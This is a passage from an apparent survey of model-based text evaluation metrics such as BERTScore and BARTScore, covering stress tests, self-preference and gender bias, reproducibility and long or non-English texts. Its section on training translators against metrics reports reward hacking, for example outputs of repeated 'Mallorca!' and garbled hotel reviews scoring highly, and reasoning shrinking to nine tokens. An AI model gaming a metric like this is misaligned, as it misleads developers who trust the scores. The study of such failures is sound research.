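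BARTScore can handle some kinds of predictable text. He and colleagues also strung common phrases together at random, such as "in the middle of" and "as part of the". GPT-2, scoring without a source or reference, assigned these strings higher probability than real Wikipedia passages. The strings caused no problem for the translation and summary metrics, probably because random phrases have little to do with the source or reference, whereas a summary with a repeated ending still begins with a good summary.

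### Changing the order

He et al. switched random pairs of sentences to disturb the order of events without changing any words. Among the variants of the three metrics, only the recall score of the BARTScore version trained on paraphrases failed this test.

The recall version takes the damaged candidate as input, and BART has to predict only the well-ordered reference. The facts it needs for this are still in the candidate. BART's original training may make this worse, because it consisted partly of restoring documents whose sentences had been shuffled. BARTScore's recall also failed several tests that removed prepositions and other small words or damaged the punctuation. This could also be because the errors were in the input and not in the text BART had to predict.

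Passing this test shows only that the score fell, not that it fell enough. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, used a stricter standard. They asked 15 people with a background in language processing to rate how severely each kind of damage should be penalized, from 0 to 10, and compared these penalties with the drop in each metric's score. If people would take off 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a metric's score falls by only 0.1, the metric is off by 0.5, even though it passes the simpler test.

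By this standard, most of the metrics that Sai and colleagues tried on summaries were not sensitive enough to reordered or repeated sentences. For jumbled words, such as "We badminton every evening play", MoverScore's penalties were close to the human ones, unlike BERTScore's.

### Does full coverage protect MoverScore?

He and colleagues tested MoverScore on both summaries and translations, and reported no failures for it in either their list of failures or the appendix. But the appendix's tables of copying and repetition scores omit MoverScore, so they don't show how large its penalties were.

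One possible explanation is that optimal transport must use all the weight in both texts. In the invented summary example, cutting the second half raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.79. With equal weights, however, the transport similarity would fall from 0.75 to 0.70, because half the candidate's weight would have to move to the part of the reference the candidate no longer covers. A copied article has the opposite problem, since most of its weight belongs to details the reference omits.

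Repetition should also lower the score. In "man walks two dogs two dogs two dogs", the words "two" and "dogs" hold three quarters of the weight, but they hold only half in the reference, so the extra quarter has to move to "man" and "walks". If different words have a similarity of 0.4, the average similarity falls from 1 to 0.85, even with fixed word vectors.

This is an inference from the formula, and the experiments did not test it. MoverScore also differs from BERTScore in its vectors, word weights and preprocessing, and any of these could have helped. Running the truncation test with both kinds of matching on the same vectors would largely settle whether full coverage was the reason. Full coverage can't explain why MoverScore passed the sentence-switching test, because the matching itself ignores where a word stands in the text. Contextual vectors are the more likely reason, and BERTScore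 uses them too.

Strict transport handles texts of different lengths poorly, and *Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao Document Distance* (2019) names summarisation as a task where this problem is especially serious. A concise summary may lose points for being short, much as one that stops halfway does.

### Reporting more than one number

He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight in the F score. The usual formula for a weighted F score is:

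F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1, and a larger β gives recall more influence. In the invented summary example, β = 2 gives 0.75 for the complete summary and 0.73 for the cut one, so the score now falls. More weight on recall would not reveal the deletions in the policy brief, because they leave recall almost unchanged. Its weighted score would be 0.862 for the full text, 0.863 with a quarter missing and 0.861 with half missing.

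Recall alone would also be a poor choice because it rewards copying the source. The researchers therefore suggest combining metrics with different weaknesses. A simple count works well for detecting repetition. The share of four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones rose from 0.7% in the original Wikipedia passages to 38% after 30 extra copies, so a developer who reports this share alongside BARTScore would notice the repetition.

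A metric that fails a test isn't necessarily worse than its rivals overall. BLEU passed all the translation tests, yet metrics based on pretrained models usually follow human ratings more closely. The tests also give little evidence of how often such errors occur. Few current systems would repeat a phrase 30 times, but many might leave out the last point of a long summary. He et al. acknowledge that their artificial errors don't cover real ones well and that they scored only English texts.

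A metric whose score drops when a text is damaged may still rank errors poorly. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested 14 metrics by making 35 kinds of changes to English translations from ten languages, altering one thing at a time. They class a repeated word as a minor error, a missing phrase as major and a missing subject as critical. Metrics based on pretrained models detected the changes far better than metrics that count shared words or characters. But the metrics tested sometimes had trouble separating minor errors, such as a repeated word, from a wrong number or gender that changes the meaning. To check whether a metric penalises missing content enough, a developer could delete a sentence from some good outputs and compare the drop in score with the effect of a harmless rewording.

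## Do they favour certain systems or writers, and can they be gamed?

BARTScore tends to favour text from the model it runs on, and a translation model trained to raise its BARTScore can end up writing nonsense. Training with BERTScore was much more stable in the same experiment. However, BERTScore often scores machine-written captions above human ones. All three metrics can give different scores to sentences that differ only in "he" and "she".

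### Does a model prefer its own writing?

A summarisation system usually builds its summary from tokens to which its model assigns high probability. If a likelihood metric uses the same model, the summary is likely to get a high score whatever its quality.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, by He and colleagues, reports an experiment with two sizes of BART and two sizes of T5, all fine-tuned on the same CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Each model wrote summaries, then scored all four models' summaries using the reference-free faithfulness version of BARTScore. Scores closer to 0 are better.

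| Writer | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 |

Each of the four evaluators gave its own summaries the highest score. Differences in quality can't explain this, because BART-large scored its own summaries 0.111 above T5-base's, while T5-base scored its own 0.118 above BART-large's.

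He and colleagues conclude that the bias extends to other sizes of the same model, but their table supports this only weakly. With its own summaries excluded, BART-large scored BART-base 0.032 higher than the better T5 model. Two other evaluators gave their own family an advantage of 0.006 or less, and T5-small scored BART-base slightly higher than T5-base.

The effect was weaker when BARTScore used references. The precision version, using a BART model also fine-tuned on paraphrases, gave BART-large −3.762, T5-base −3.786, BART-base −3.790 and T5-small −3.847, so the ranking no longer grouped the systems by model family. But no T5 evaluator scored the summaries against references, so it isn't clear how much bias remained. He et al. advise against using a likelihood metric to grade a system built on the same model, or to compare systems when only some of them share the metric's model.

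In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) repeated the test on a larger scale, using 20 likelihood evaluators based on BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and Cohere's model. They used 500 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM. Evaluators again favoured text generated by the models they were based on, most strongly when the evaluator and generator matched in size and fine-tuning data. The bias was again clearer without references.

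Shared training data also affected scores. T5 evaluators fine-tuned on XSUM gave higher scores to summaries from a BART model fine-tuned on XSUM than to those from plain T5. When used without a reference, most BARTScore and GPTScore evaluators also scored longer summaries higher, and plain BART wrote some of the longest. Some of BART's high scores may therefore reflect length rather than a bias towards BART.

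### Predictable text and language-model judges

Self-preference may be part of a broader preference for predictable text. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) applied BARTScore's method to newer Llama and Qwen models. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the more likely a text was, the more its score tended to exceed the human rating. The Spearman correlation was 0.381 on summaries and 0.352 on translations.

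A positive result is hard to avoid when the score is itself a likelihood. If the scores and the human ratings have the same spread and a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores and the amount by which they exceed the ratings is √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5, whatever causes the disagreement. The measure is therefore weak evidence of a specific bias towards predictable text.

Wang and colleagues' remedy combines a large and a small model from the same family. For each token, it subtracts a tenth of the small model's probability from the large model's and uses the absolute value of the result in place of the usual probability. With Llama models of eight and three billion parameters, the bias measure fell to 0.240 on summaries and 0.137 on translations. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.457 to 0.498 on summaries, but only from 0.566 to 0.572 on translations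 scored without references.

Taking the absolute value can raise the score of a word that only the weaker model expects. In one translation, the large Qwen model gave "logo" a probability of 0.0005 and the small one gave it 0.066. The resulting score was 0.006, about 13 times the large model's probability. In this case, the higher score moved the best translation into first place.

Language-model judges can have a similar bias, but the evidence is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own output, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question, not because it recognises its writing. After they controlled for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically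 significant.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human raters and six unrelated judges, and most judges still favoured models from their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own output. It also cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, in which judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity (text a model finds easy to predict), whoever wrote it. Using a judge from another family would therefore not remove that bias.

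### Extractive summaries and typical captions

Yuan and colleagues found that BARTScore is also worse at telling good systems from bad among extractive summarisers, which copy sentences from the article, than among abstractive ones, which write their own. They compared its rankings of 10 extractive and 14 abstractive systems on REALSumm with rankings based on human ratings. They expected this weakness to matter less as abstractive systems became more common.

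They don't explain the difference. One possibility is that extractive summaries all consist of fluent sentences from the article and differ mainly in which sentences they include, so BARTScore has fewer differences in wording to measure.

BERTScore can score a system's output higher than human-written text, even when the references are also human-written. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) used datasets with several human texts for each image, video or source sentence. They scored each human text against the others, then scored a system's output against the same references. They also looked for a single training sentence that would get a high BLEU score when used as the caption for every item in the captioning test sets. The table shows rescaled BERTScores.

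| Dataset | Human text | System output | One fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO image captions | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.373 |
| VATEX video captions, English | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| VATEX video captions, Chinese | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.531 |
| Chinese-to-English translations | 0.69 | 0.68 | – |

The system's captions got higher BERTScores than human captions on all three captioning sets. This is probably because a captioning system learns to write typical captions, while individual people mention unusual details that the other references lack. On translations, the difference in BERTScore was too small to matter, although the system scored higher on BLEU (41.8 to 38.2). Caglayan and colleagues collected no human ratings of these texts, so the scores don't prove that the human captions were better.

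The fixed sentences are clearer evidence of a problem. For the English videos, "A man is working out in front of a group of people" scored 0.500, although the same sentence was used whatever the video showed. The comparison with human text slightly favours the fixed sentence, because it had one more reference to match than the human text did. But the search maximised BLEU, so a search for a high BERTScore might have found a sentence that scored higher.

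Caglayan and colleagues also changed every "woman" in one set of human COCO captions to "man". BERTScore fell only from 0.551 to 0.549, partly because "woman" made up 0.54% of the words. A developer could easily fail to notice that a system made this mistake every time.

### "He" and "she"

*BERTScore is Unfair* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) tests whether metrics give equal scores to two candidates that differ only in a word for a social group. In one example, the reference is a sentence about a carpenter who built a desk for a clerk because the clerk needed one. The candidates replace the second mention of the clerk with "she" or "he". The reference doesn't indicate the clerk's gender, but BERTScore gave the "she" candidate 70.14 and the "he" candidate 38.87 on a scale from 0 to 100. MoverScore gave them 59.00 and 28.68, and BARTScore 71.17 and 61.59.

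The gender test has 396 such pairs. The researchers built smaller sets, with 62 to 179 pairs each, for race, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status. The table shows the average gap between the paired scores, regardless of which was higher. For gender, it also shows the net difference, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

| Metric | Gender, average gap | Gender, after cancelling | All six attributes, average gap |
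|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| BERTScore | 6.99 | 4.43 | 6.30 |
| MoverScore | 13.24 | 1.67 | 7.84 |
| BARTScore | 9.47 | 3.54 | 4.92 |
| PRISM | 7.13 | 1.31 | 5.82 |
| BLEURT | 27.08 | 7.92 | 14.15 |

MoverScore had a larger gender gap than BERTScore, but most of it disappeared once differences in opposite directions cancelled out, because MoverScore often scored the two candidates differently without consistently favouring the stereotype. Sun and colleagues prefer the uncancelled gap because each affected text still gets an unfair score. The cancelled gap may matter more to a developer comparing systems over a large test set.

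BLEU's gap is small only because the reference usually contains neither "he" nor "she", so both count equally as mismatches. The gaps are also hard to compare across metrics, because the researchers rescaled each metric's scores so that the lowest in a dataset became 0 and the highest 100. The gender candidates are near-copies of their references, so a seven-point gap could be small on BERTScore's ordinary scale.

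The word matches behind the scores help explain the gaps. In a sentence about a nurse, MoverScore matched "she" to "nurse" but "he" to "the". The underlying BERT model had learned that "she" and "nurse" often go together.

Sun and colleagues tested three remedies for gender bias:

- Use a language model trained to reduce the bias. The best one learned from text in which a program had swapped gendered words. It cut the gap from 4.39 to 2.09 for BERTScore and from 6.68 to 1.86 for MoverScore, compared with the ordinary BERT-large model. The correlation with human ratings of translation systems barely changed for BERTScore (0.796 to 0.794) and fell slightly for MoverScore (0.789 to 0.777).
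- Add small trainable layers, called adapters, and train them to give both candidates the same score. With the smaller BERT, BERTScore's gap fell from 8.73 to 4.21. With the smaller BART, BARTScore's gap fell from 3.67 to 2.35, but its correlation with human ratings of summaries also fell, from 0.325 to 0.307.
- Use BARTScore's recall instead of its precision. With BART-large, the gap was 3.69 for recall and 14.17 for precision.

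The third remedy probably works because precision includes the probability of "he" or "she", while recall uses the pronoun only as input for predicting the reference. The remedy needs no extra training, and recall's average correlation with human ratings on the translation data was 0.744, compared with 0.763 for the F score. But recall has other weaknesses, such as rewarding text that copies the source.

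The researchers also conclude that the type of metric matters more than the underlying model. This is true of BERTScore's average gap over all six attributes, which ranged only from 5.13 to 6.30 across five models. But the model mattered a great deal for gender, where the gap ranged from 3.75 with RoBERTa-base to 8.73 with BERT-base.

### Dialects

A metric can also penalise a correct text because it is in a dialect. According to the survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024), Sun et al. (2023) raised this concern and proposed a metric called NANO as a remedy, and models pretrained with NANO can help with robustness to dialects.

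*A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) uses a test based on the same team's work. The test takes different translations of a sentence, all rated perfect by people, and edits one to change its meaning. A metric fails if it gives the changed version a similarity score at least as high as that of another correct translation with different spelling.

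BERTScore seems prone to penalising a dialect spelling more than a wrong word. An unfamiliar spelling can split into several tokens, each of which counts in the average, while a wrong word in standard spelling may be a single token. Anyone who uses BERTScore on dialect text should first test whether this happens, because the usual correlations with human ratings come mostly from standard language.

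### Training a translator to raise its score

A metric that works reasonably well on ordinary translations may fail once a system learns to exploit it. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models in the usual way on human translations. They then trained the models further to score well on one of several metrics, a method called minimum risk training.

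For each source sentence, the translation model produced 12 candidates, and the metric scored them. Training then shifted probability towards the higher-scoring ones. Suppose there are only three candidates, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected score is 0.71. Moving 0.1 of the probability from the first to the third raises it to 0.73. The metric doesn't change during training, so if it scores some bad translations highly, training can make the model more likely to produce them.

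The table shows the changes at the point where the target metric was highest.

| Direction | Target metric | Change in target | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | BERTScore | +0.12% | 0.00% | +0.12% | +0.65% |
| German to English | BARTScore | +39.02% | −99.68% | −154.39% | −547.63% |
| German to English | BLEURT | +0.36% | −1.27% | −0.50% | +2.58% |
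| English to German | BERTScore | +0.69% | +0.70% | +0.69% | +4.61% |
| English to German | BARTScore | +92.15% | −100.00% | −176.84% | −574.39% |
| English to German | BLEURT | +14.96% | −100.00% | −107.48% | −435.00% |

A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative. With BARTScore as the target, BLEU fell by at least 98% in five of the six translation directions tested. In the sixth, Finnish to English, BARTScore rose by only 1.2% and BLEU fell by 7.9%.

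The German-to-English translator's most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated many times, which it produced for 141 of the 3,003 test sentences. The second most common, which it produced 137 times, differed only in the number of repeats. This is the same weakness for repeated text that appears in stress tests, but here the repetition came from the translator rather than from researchers.

Yan and colleagues also trained the translator with BARTScore's recall alone as the target. It learned suffixes that it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score, so recall is not a safe target either.

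BLEURT failed in a different way, by giving high scores to unrelated text. When translating into German, the model often produced a garbled hotel review, whatever the source sentence was. BLEURT scored this review 0.869 against the reference "123" and 0.834 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The translation training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such sentences easy to produce. BLEURT is trained on human ratings, so this training does not automatically make a metric harder to game than a zero-shot one.

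BERTScore never collapsed, but it rose by less than 1% in every translation direction. COMET rose in five of the six directions, so the translations may have improved slightly. Yan and colleagues had no human ratings of the results and relied on other metrics and on reading the output. The translator's own candidates covered only a small range of possible texts, so a wider search might find weaknesses in BERTScore that this training missed. Yan and colleagues did not test MoverScore.

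Two remedies prevented the collapse with BLEURT. The first gave 40% or 60% of the weight to the ordinary training objective, which rewards the words of the human translation. The second combined BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, so that a sentence had to score well on both metrics.

The combined metrics kept the translator's output varied. With BLEURT alone, the outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences (2^6.58 ≈ 96). With either combination, the entropy was 11.55 bits, the same as for the human translations and almost the maximum for 3,003 sentences (log₂ 3,003 ≈ 11.55). Yan and colleagues tried these remedies only with BLEURT, so their results don't show whether the remedies would work for BARTScore.

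### Rewarding a model for a likely reference answer

Since 2025, researchers have also used likelihood to train models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to a reference answer. This resembles BARTScore's recall, which also measures how likely the reference is given the generated text, but here the model being trained is the evaluator.

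*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced a version called VeriFree, which uses the probability of the whole answer, so it needs no program to recognise a correct answer in different wording. *RLPR* (2025) instead averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and notes that VeriFree used only answers shorter than seven tokens.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards. The table shows its results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of problems with short answers, and on mathematical proofs.

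| Training | MATH problems solved | Average log-likelihood of reference proofs | Length of reasoning on proofs, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | −1.29 | 474 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 42.7% | – | – |
| Probability of the reference | 44.2% | −1.29 | 470 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | −1.12 | 9 |
| Average log-likelihood | 43.7% | −1.12 | 9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4% | −1.11 | 5 |

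On short answers, when the model gave its most probable answer, quality rose with the score, and all three likelihood rewards did about as well as checking whether the answer was correct. When the model sampled its answers at random, the average log-likelihood reward reached only 34.8%, compared with 41.4% for the correctness reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that training with log-likelihood leads a model to leave some probability on every plausible answer, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

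The probability reward failed on proofs because long answers have tiny probabilities. A 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹² at the untrained model's average log-probability of −1.29 per token, and even a large relative improvement leaves it too small to guide training. Logarithms and per-token averages avoid this problem, and both raised the likelihood of the reference proofs.

But they did so by almost eliminating the reasoning, which shrank to nine tokens, including formatting. The result was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning may have shrunk partly because the untrained model gave the reference a higher likelihood after shorter reasoning, so training initially rewarded brevity. On short-answer problems, the reasoning later grew back. On proofs, penalising short reasoning kept it longer but made the results worse.

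This failure is much less dramatic than "Mallorca!", probably because the model can't change the text that the reward scores. It can only change its reasoning and its own predictions, and part of the training directly teaches it to predict the reference. However, Kwiatkowski and colleagues judged the proofs only by the likelihood of the references. A higher likelihood means the model predicts human proofs better, but their experiment doesn't establish whether it also writes better ones.

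## Can scores be compared across settings, papers and languages?

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same texts, model and settings, and many papers don't give enough detail for readers to check. In 2022, Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of four metrics that use BERT and ran into serious problems with three of them. Comparisons are even harder for long texts, which the software may cut short, and for languages other than English, where it may switch to another model.

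### Is 0.85 a good BERTScore?

Zhang and colleagues scored several public translation systems with BERTScore, with and without rescaling. The table shows F1 for one system in each of three translation directions. The last column is the baseline (the typical score of two unrelated sentences), calculated from the other two numbers.

| Direction | Model behind BERTScore | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 | Implied baseline |
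|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Multilingual BERT | 0.8674 | 0.6558 | 0.61 |
| English to French | Multilingual BERT | 0.8899 | 0.7061 | 0.63 |
| German to English | RoBERTa-large | 0.9433 | 0.6642 | 0.83 |

The German-to-English system has the highest raw score, but the English-to-French system has the highest rescaled score. Rescaling preserves the ranking of scores that share a baseline, but these three have different baselines. Neither column shows which system translates best, because the texts and languages also differ.

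A raw score of 0.85 would become about 0.61 after rescaling with the German baseline in the first row, but only 0.11 with the English baseline in the last row. Someone who assumes 0.85 is a high score could therefore think a text is good when its RoBERTa-large score is barely above that of an unrelated sentence.

### Why the scores crowd together

If a model's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the cosine similarity between random words would average 0. In many language models the average is far higher, a property known as anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) explains that if random words had an average similarity of 0.99, two words with a similarity of 0.95 would be unusually different. The paper therefore subtracts the average for random words before interpreting a similarity, much as BERTScore's rescaling uses random sentences as a baseline.

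A few large "rogue" entries in the vectors can cause much of the crowding, according to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), because the cosine is a sum with one term per entry and these entries dominate it. For example, (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1) have a cosine of 25/26, or about 0.96, but would have a cosine of 0 without the shared 5. Greedy matching probably raises BERTScore's baseline further, because it keeps only the best match for each token.

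How tightly word vectors crowd together (their anisotropy) depends on the model and the layer. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) compared 1,000 random words and found much more anisotropy in XLNet and GPT-2 than in BERT. In BERT and XLNet, it increased with every layer, so a higher layer can give a higher raw score without matching words any better. Newer models vary even more. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined six recent language models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the model with the next highest level.

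Severe crowding also makes words harder to tell apart. *Lost in State Space* (2026) points out that the typical angle between two vectors is about a tenth as large at an average cosine of 0.9999 as at 0.99. Rescaling the final score can't undo this, but subtracting the average vector before matching may help.

Researchers disagree about how crowded the vectors are. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that the average cosine doesn't really measure how evenly vectors fill the space, and that some earlier estimates used as few as 1,000 pairs of points from clouds of millions. Its own estimates, from 250,000 pairs, showed much less crowding. This dispute doesn't affect BERTScore's baselines, which come directly from the scores of random sentence pairs.

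### Which settings does a reader need?

The BERTScore package prints a code with each result. The code records the model, the layer, whether the score uses idf weights or rescaling, and the versions of the package and of Transformers, the library that runs the model. Under the default English settings, it begins "roberta-large_L17_no-idf". Zhang and colleagues ask users to publish this code with their scores.

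The BERTScore paper attributes its German-to-English scores to the smaller English BERT in the text, but to RoBERTa-large in the code beside it. The code is probably right, because the implied baseline of 0.83 matches the one in the package's RoBERTa-large example.

Software updates can change scores. One release of the bert-score package fixed a bug with multiple references, and another corrected the recall of empty candidates, which had been above zero. Switching to a faster tokenizer also changes the scores. The latest release, *bert-score 0.3.13* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023), came out in February 2023, but users can run it with different versions of Transformers.

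The code doesn't cover everything. A paper should also report:

- Which score it uses: precision, recall or F1.
- The texts behind any idf weights.
- The number of references per candidate. BERTScore keeps the highest score, so an extra reference can raise a candidate's score but never lower it.
- Any changes to the text, including the treatment of capitals, spaces, punctuation and word pieces.
- The maximum length, and how many texts exceeded it.

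Scores called "BERTScore" can come from different software. Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, for example, is a separate implementation that lets users set their own maximum length. Two scores from the same model can also use different layers. PyPI's *Modern BERTScore for Fast Inference* appears to use layer 12 of ModernBERT-base, a recent encoder, judging by its model names, while *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, uses layer 22.

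To compare BARTScore results, readers need to know the checkpoint (the exact trained version of the model), the direction of scoring and any prompt. The checkpoint can change how closely scores match human ratings, but a paper could report any version simply as "BARTScore". In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BARTScore on four datasets and compared each version's scores with human ratings of factual consistency for summaries of US government reports. Pearson's r was 0.19 after fine-tuning on scientific papers from arXiv, 0.36 on book summaries, 0.38 on medical papers and 0.51 on government reports.

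### Which published results could be reproduced?

Chen and colleagues studied BERTScore, MoverScore and two later metrics, BaryScore and SentSim. BaryScore uses optimal transport both to combine BERT's layers and to compare texts. SentSim compares a translation directly with its source. The team used the original code and data where possible.

BERTScore's results on the 2018 translations into English were reproduced almost exactly. Its average Kendall's τ was 0.354, compared with 0.353 in the original paper, and no language's τ differed by more than about 0.003.

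For MoverScore, the team exactly reproduced five of the seven correlations on the 2017 translations. The exceptions were Finnish (0.821 instead of 0.835) and Latvian (0.717 instead of 0.746), which Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce either. MoverScore's creators explained privately that they had changed the preprocessing for these two languages, which they hadn't disclosed in the paper or the released code.

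MoverScore's results for summaries also matched, but those for other tasks did not. Its correlations were about 0.1 lower for image captions (a 13% drop) and 0.06 lower for descriptions generated from data (a 28% drop). Chen and colleagues had to write their own evaluation scripts for these tasks because the originals weren't public, and they acknowledge that the mistake could be theirs. However, their caption script gave slightly higher correlations for BERTScore's recall than the original paper reported, so a general error in that script is less likely.

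The main problem with BaryScore's published results was the scores for competing metrics. The table compares the average Pearson correlations that BaryScore's creators published for the 2015 and 2016 translations with Chen and colleagues' reproductions. Both MoverScore and BaryScore use BERT fine-tuned on MNLI in this comparison.

| Metric | 2015, published | 2015, reproduced | 2016, published | 2016, reproduced |
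|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.685 | 0.689 |
| MoverScore | 0.704 | 0.760 | 0.657 | 0.720 |
| BaryScore | 0.773 | 0.764 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

BaryScore's published lead over MoverScore was 0.069 on the 2015 data and 0.064 on the 2016 data. In the reproduction, the leads were 0.004 and zero. BaryScore's results barely changed, so most of the published lead came from comparing it with a weak version of MoverScore. BaryScore's creators had not described the settings they used for the other metrics.

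SentSim's error was simpler. Its code read the wrong column of a data file, so it compared the metric with the translation model's log-likelihoods instead of human ratings. With the right column, the average correlation fell from 0.498 to 0.454, below both baselines it had beaten. For English to German, it fell from 0.484 to 0.062. The team could reproduce the published numbers exactly while the error was still in the code.

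### How much can preprocessing change?

Chen and colleagues then computed each metric's correlation with human ratings under several preprocessing settings and divided the standard deviation of these correlations by their mean. The table shows the results for single translations into English, averaged over three years of data. Stopwords are common words, such as "the", that some users remove before matching.

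| What varied | MoverScore, single words | MoverScore, bigrams | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopwords (three lists or none) | 1.87% | 2.04% | 7.72% |
| Texts behind the idf weights (five sets) | 1.12% | 1.94% | 0.31% |

With a typical correlation of 0.7, a variation of 7.72% is a standard deviation of 0.054, far larger than the differences between greedy matching and optimal transport when both use the same vectors. BERTScore's high figure is a reason not to add stopword removal, which it doesn't normally include. Keeping stopwords was nearly always best for single translations, except in Turkish. Averaging over many texts reduced the variation, which never exceeded 0.5% for whole systems.

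For MoverScore, the source of the idf weights occasionally mattered a great deal. On the 2019 German-to-English translations, its τ was 0.22 with weights from the test set and 0.17 with weights from random English sentences. Across all the 2019 translations into English, its average τ was 0.333 with the test set's own weights and 0.320 with weights from Wikipedia, whether from one hundred thousand documents or ten million.

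MoverScore can keep a word's first piece, keep all its pieces or average them, and this choice usually changed its correlations by less than 2%. The variation was above 4% for Turkish and Russian, which put a lot of grammar into word endings. MoverScore's default treatment of punctuation and word pieces was the best choice for single translations into English, but it was best in only 2 of 16 tests in other languages. Chen and colleagues suspect that MoverScore's creators chose the defaults to suit English.

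### Texts that don't fit

BERTScore usually ignores everything after the first 510 tokens, and BART's limit is 1,024. Many source documents are much longer. In *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023), the medical articles average 3,209 tokens and the arXiv papers 6,515. BART can therefore process about a third of an average medical article and a sixth of an average arXiv paper.

The text that remains after truncation isn't necessarily the most useful. Koh and colleagues asked people to find the passages that supported each sentence of the reference summaries for scientific papers and government reports. Truncating the documents to about 1,000 tokens removed roughly 80% of the important content, while limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens removed 40% and 20%. The second thousand tokens contained more important content than the first. If a summary correctly reports a result from the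 end of a paper, BARTScore may give it a low probability because the evidence was cut from BART's input.

One remedy is to search the source for evidence. Bishop and colleagues take each sentence of the summary, find the three most similar sentences in the document, and add the sentences on either side of each. They compute BARTScore for the summary sentence given each of these passages, keep the highest score, and average over the summary. The resulting scores followed human ratings of factual consistency more closely than the other metrics they tested on long documents. The raters for one of their long-document datasets considered the whole article, but the raters for the other saw only passages that a similar search had selected. If both searches missed the evidence, the metric and the raters could both mark a true sentence as unsupported.

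*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that BARTScore did poorly with retrieved passages, even on undamaged summaries. Most sentences got extremely low scores, perhaps because one sentence often condenses evidence from distant parts of the source. But a low log-likelihood isn't a failure as long as better summaries get higher scores.

Another remedy is to use a model that accepts longer inputs. Koh and colleagues extended BART to about 8,000 tokens and fine-tuned the model on each type of document. The resulting BARTScore correlated with factual consistency at 0.32 for scientific papers and 0.51 for government reports. SummaC, which checks each sentence with an NLI model, reached 0.32 and 0.39 without fine-tuning on those documents. Koh and colleagues didn't test BARTScore with the shorter limit, so their results don't show how much the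 extra length helped.

More recent encoders accept long texts without such changes. ModernBERT, which Warner (2025) introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, accepts up to 8,192 tokens. For longer texts, *HOLogicBench* splits the text into windows of that size that overlap by 1,024 tokens, and keeps one vector for each token in the overlap. It then matches tokens across the complete texts instead of averaging window scores.

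This solves the problem of missing text, but averaging hides small errors even more in long texts. Long texts also give each token more possible matches, so unrelated documents may score higher than the unrelated sentences used to compute the package's baselines. Anyone who rescales scores for long documents should compute a new baseline from documents of similar length.

### Do the scores work in other languages?

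The BERTScore package uses RoBERTa-large for English by default, separate BERT models for Chinese and Turkish, and multilingual BERT for most other languages. An English score and a Swahili score may therefore differ partly because they come from different models. Zhang and colleagues warn that multilingual BERT gives less stable results for languages with little training data, and recommend a language-specific model where one exists.

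No multilingual model was best in all of their tests. On the 2017 translations into Turkish, F1 had a τ of 0.628 when computed using XLM, a model trained on 100 languages, and 0.587 using multilingual BERT. For Chinese, XLM gave a Pearson's r of 0.778 and multilingual BERT gave 0.806.

The paper's Turkish-to-English results compare English candidates with English references, so their instability is not evidence about Turkish text. With only five systems, a standard 95% confidence interval for F1's correlation of 0.499 runs from about −0.69 to 0.96, which includes the 0.826 found with idf weights.

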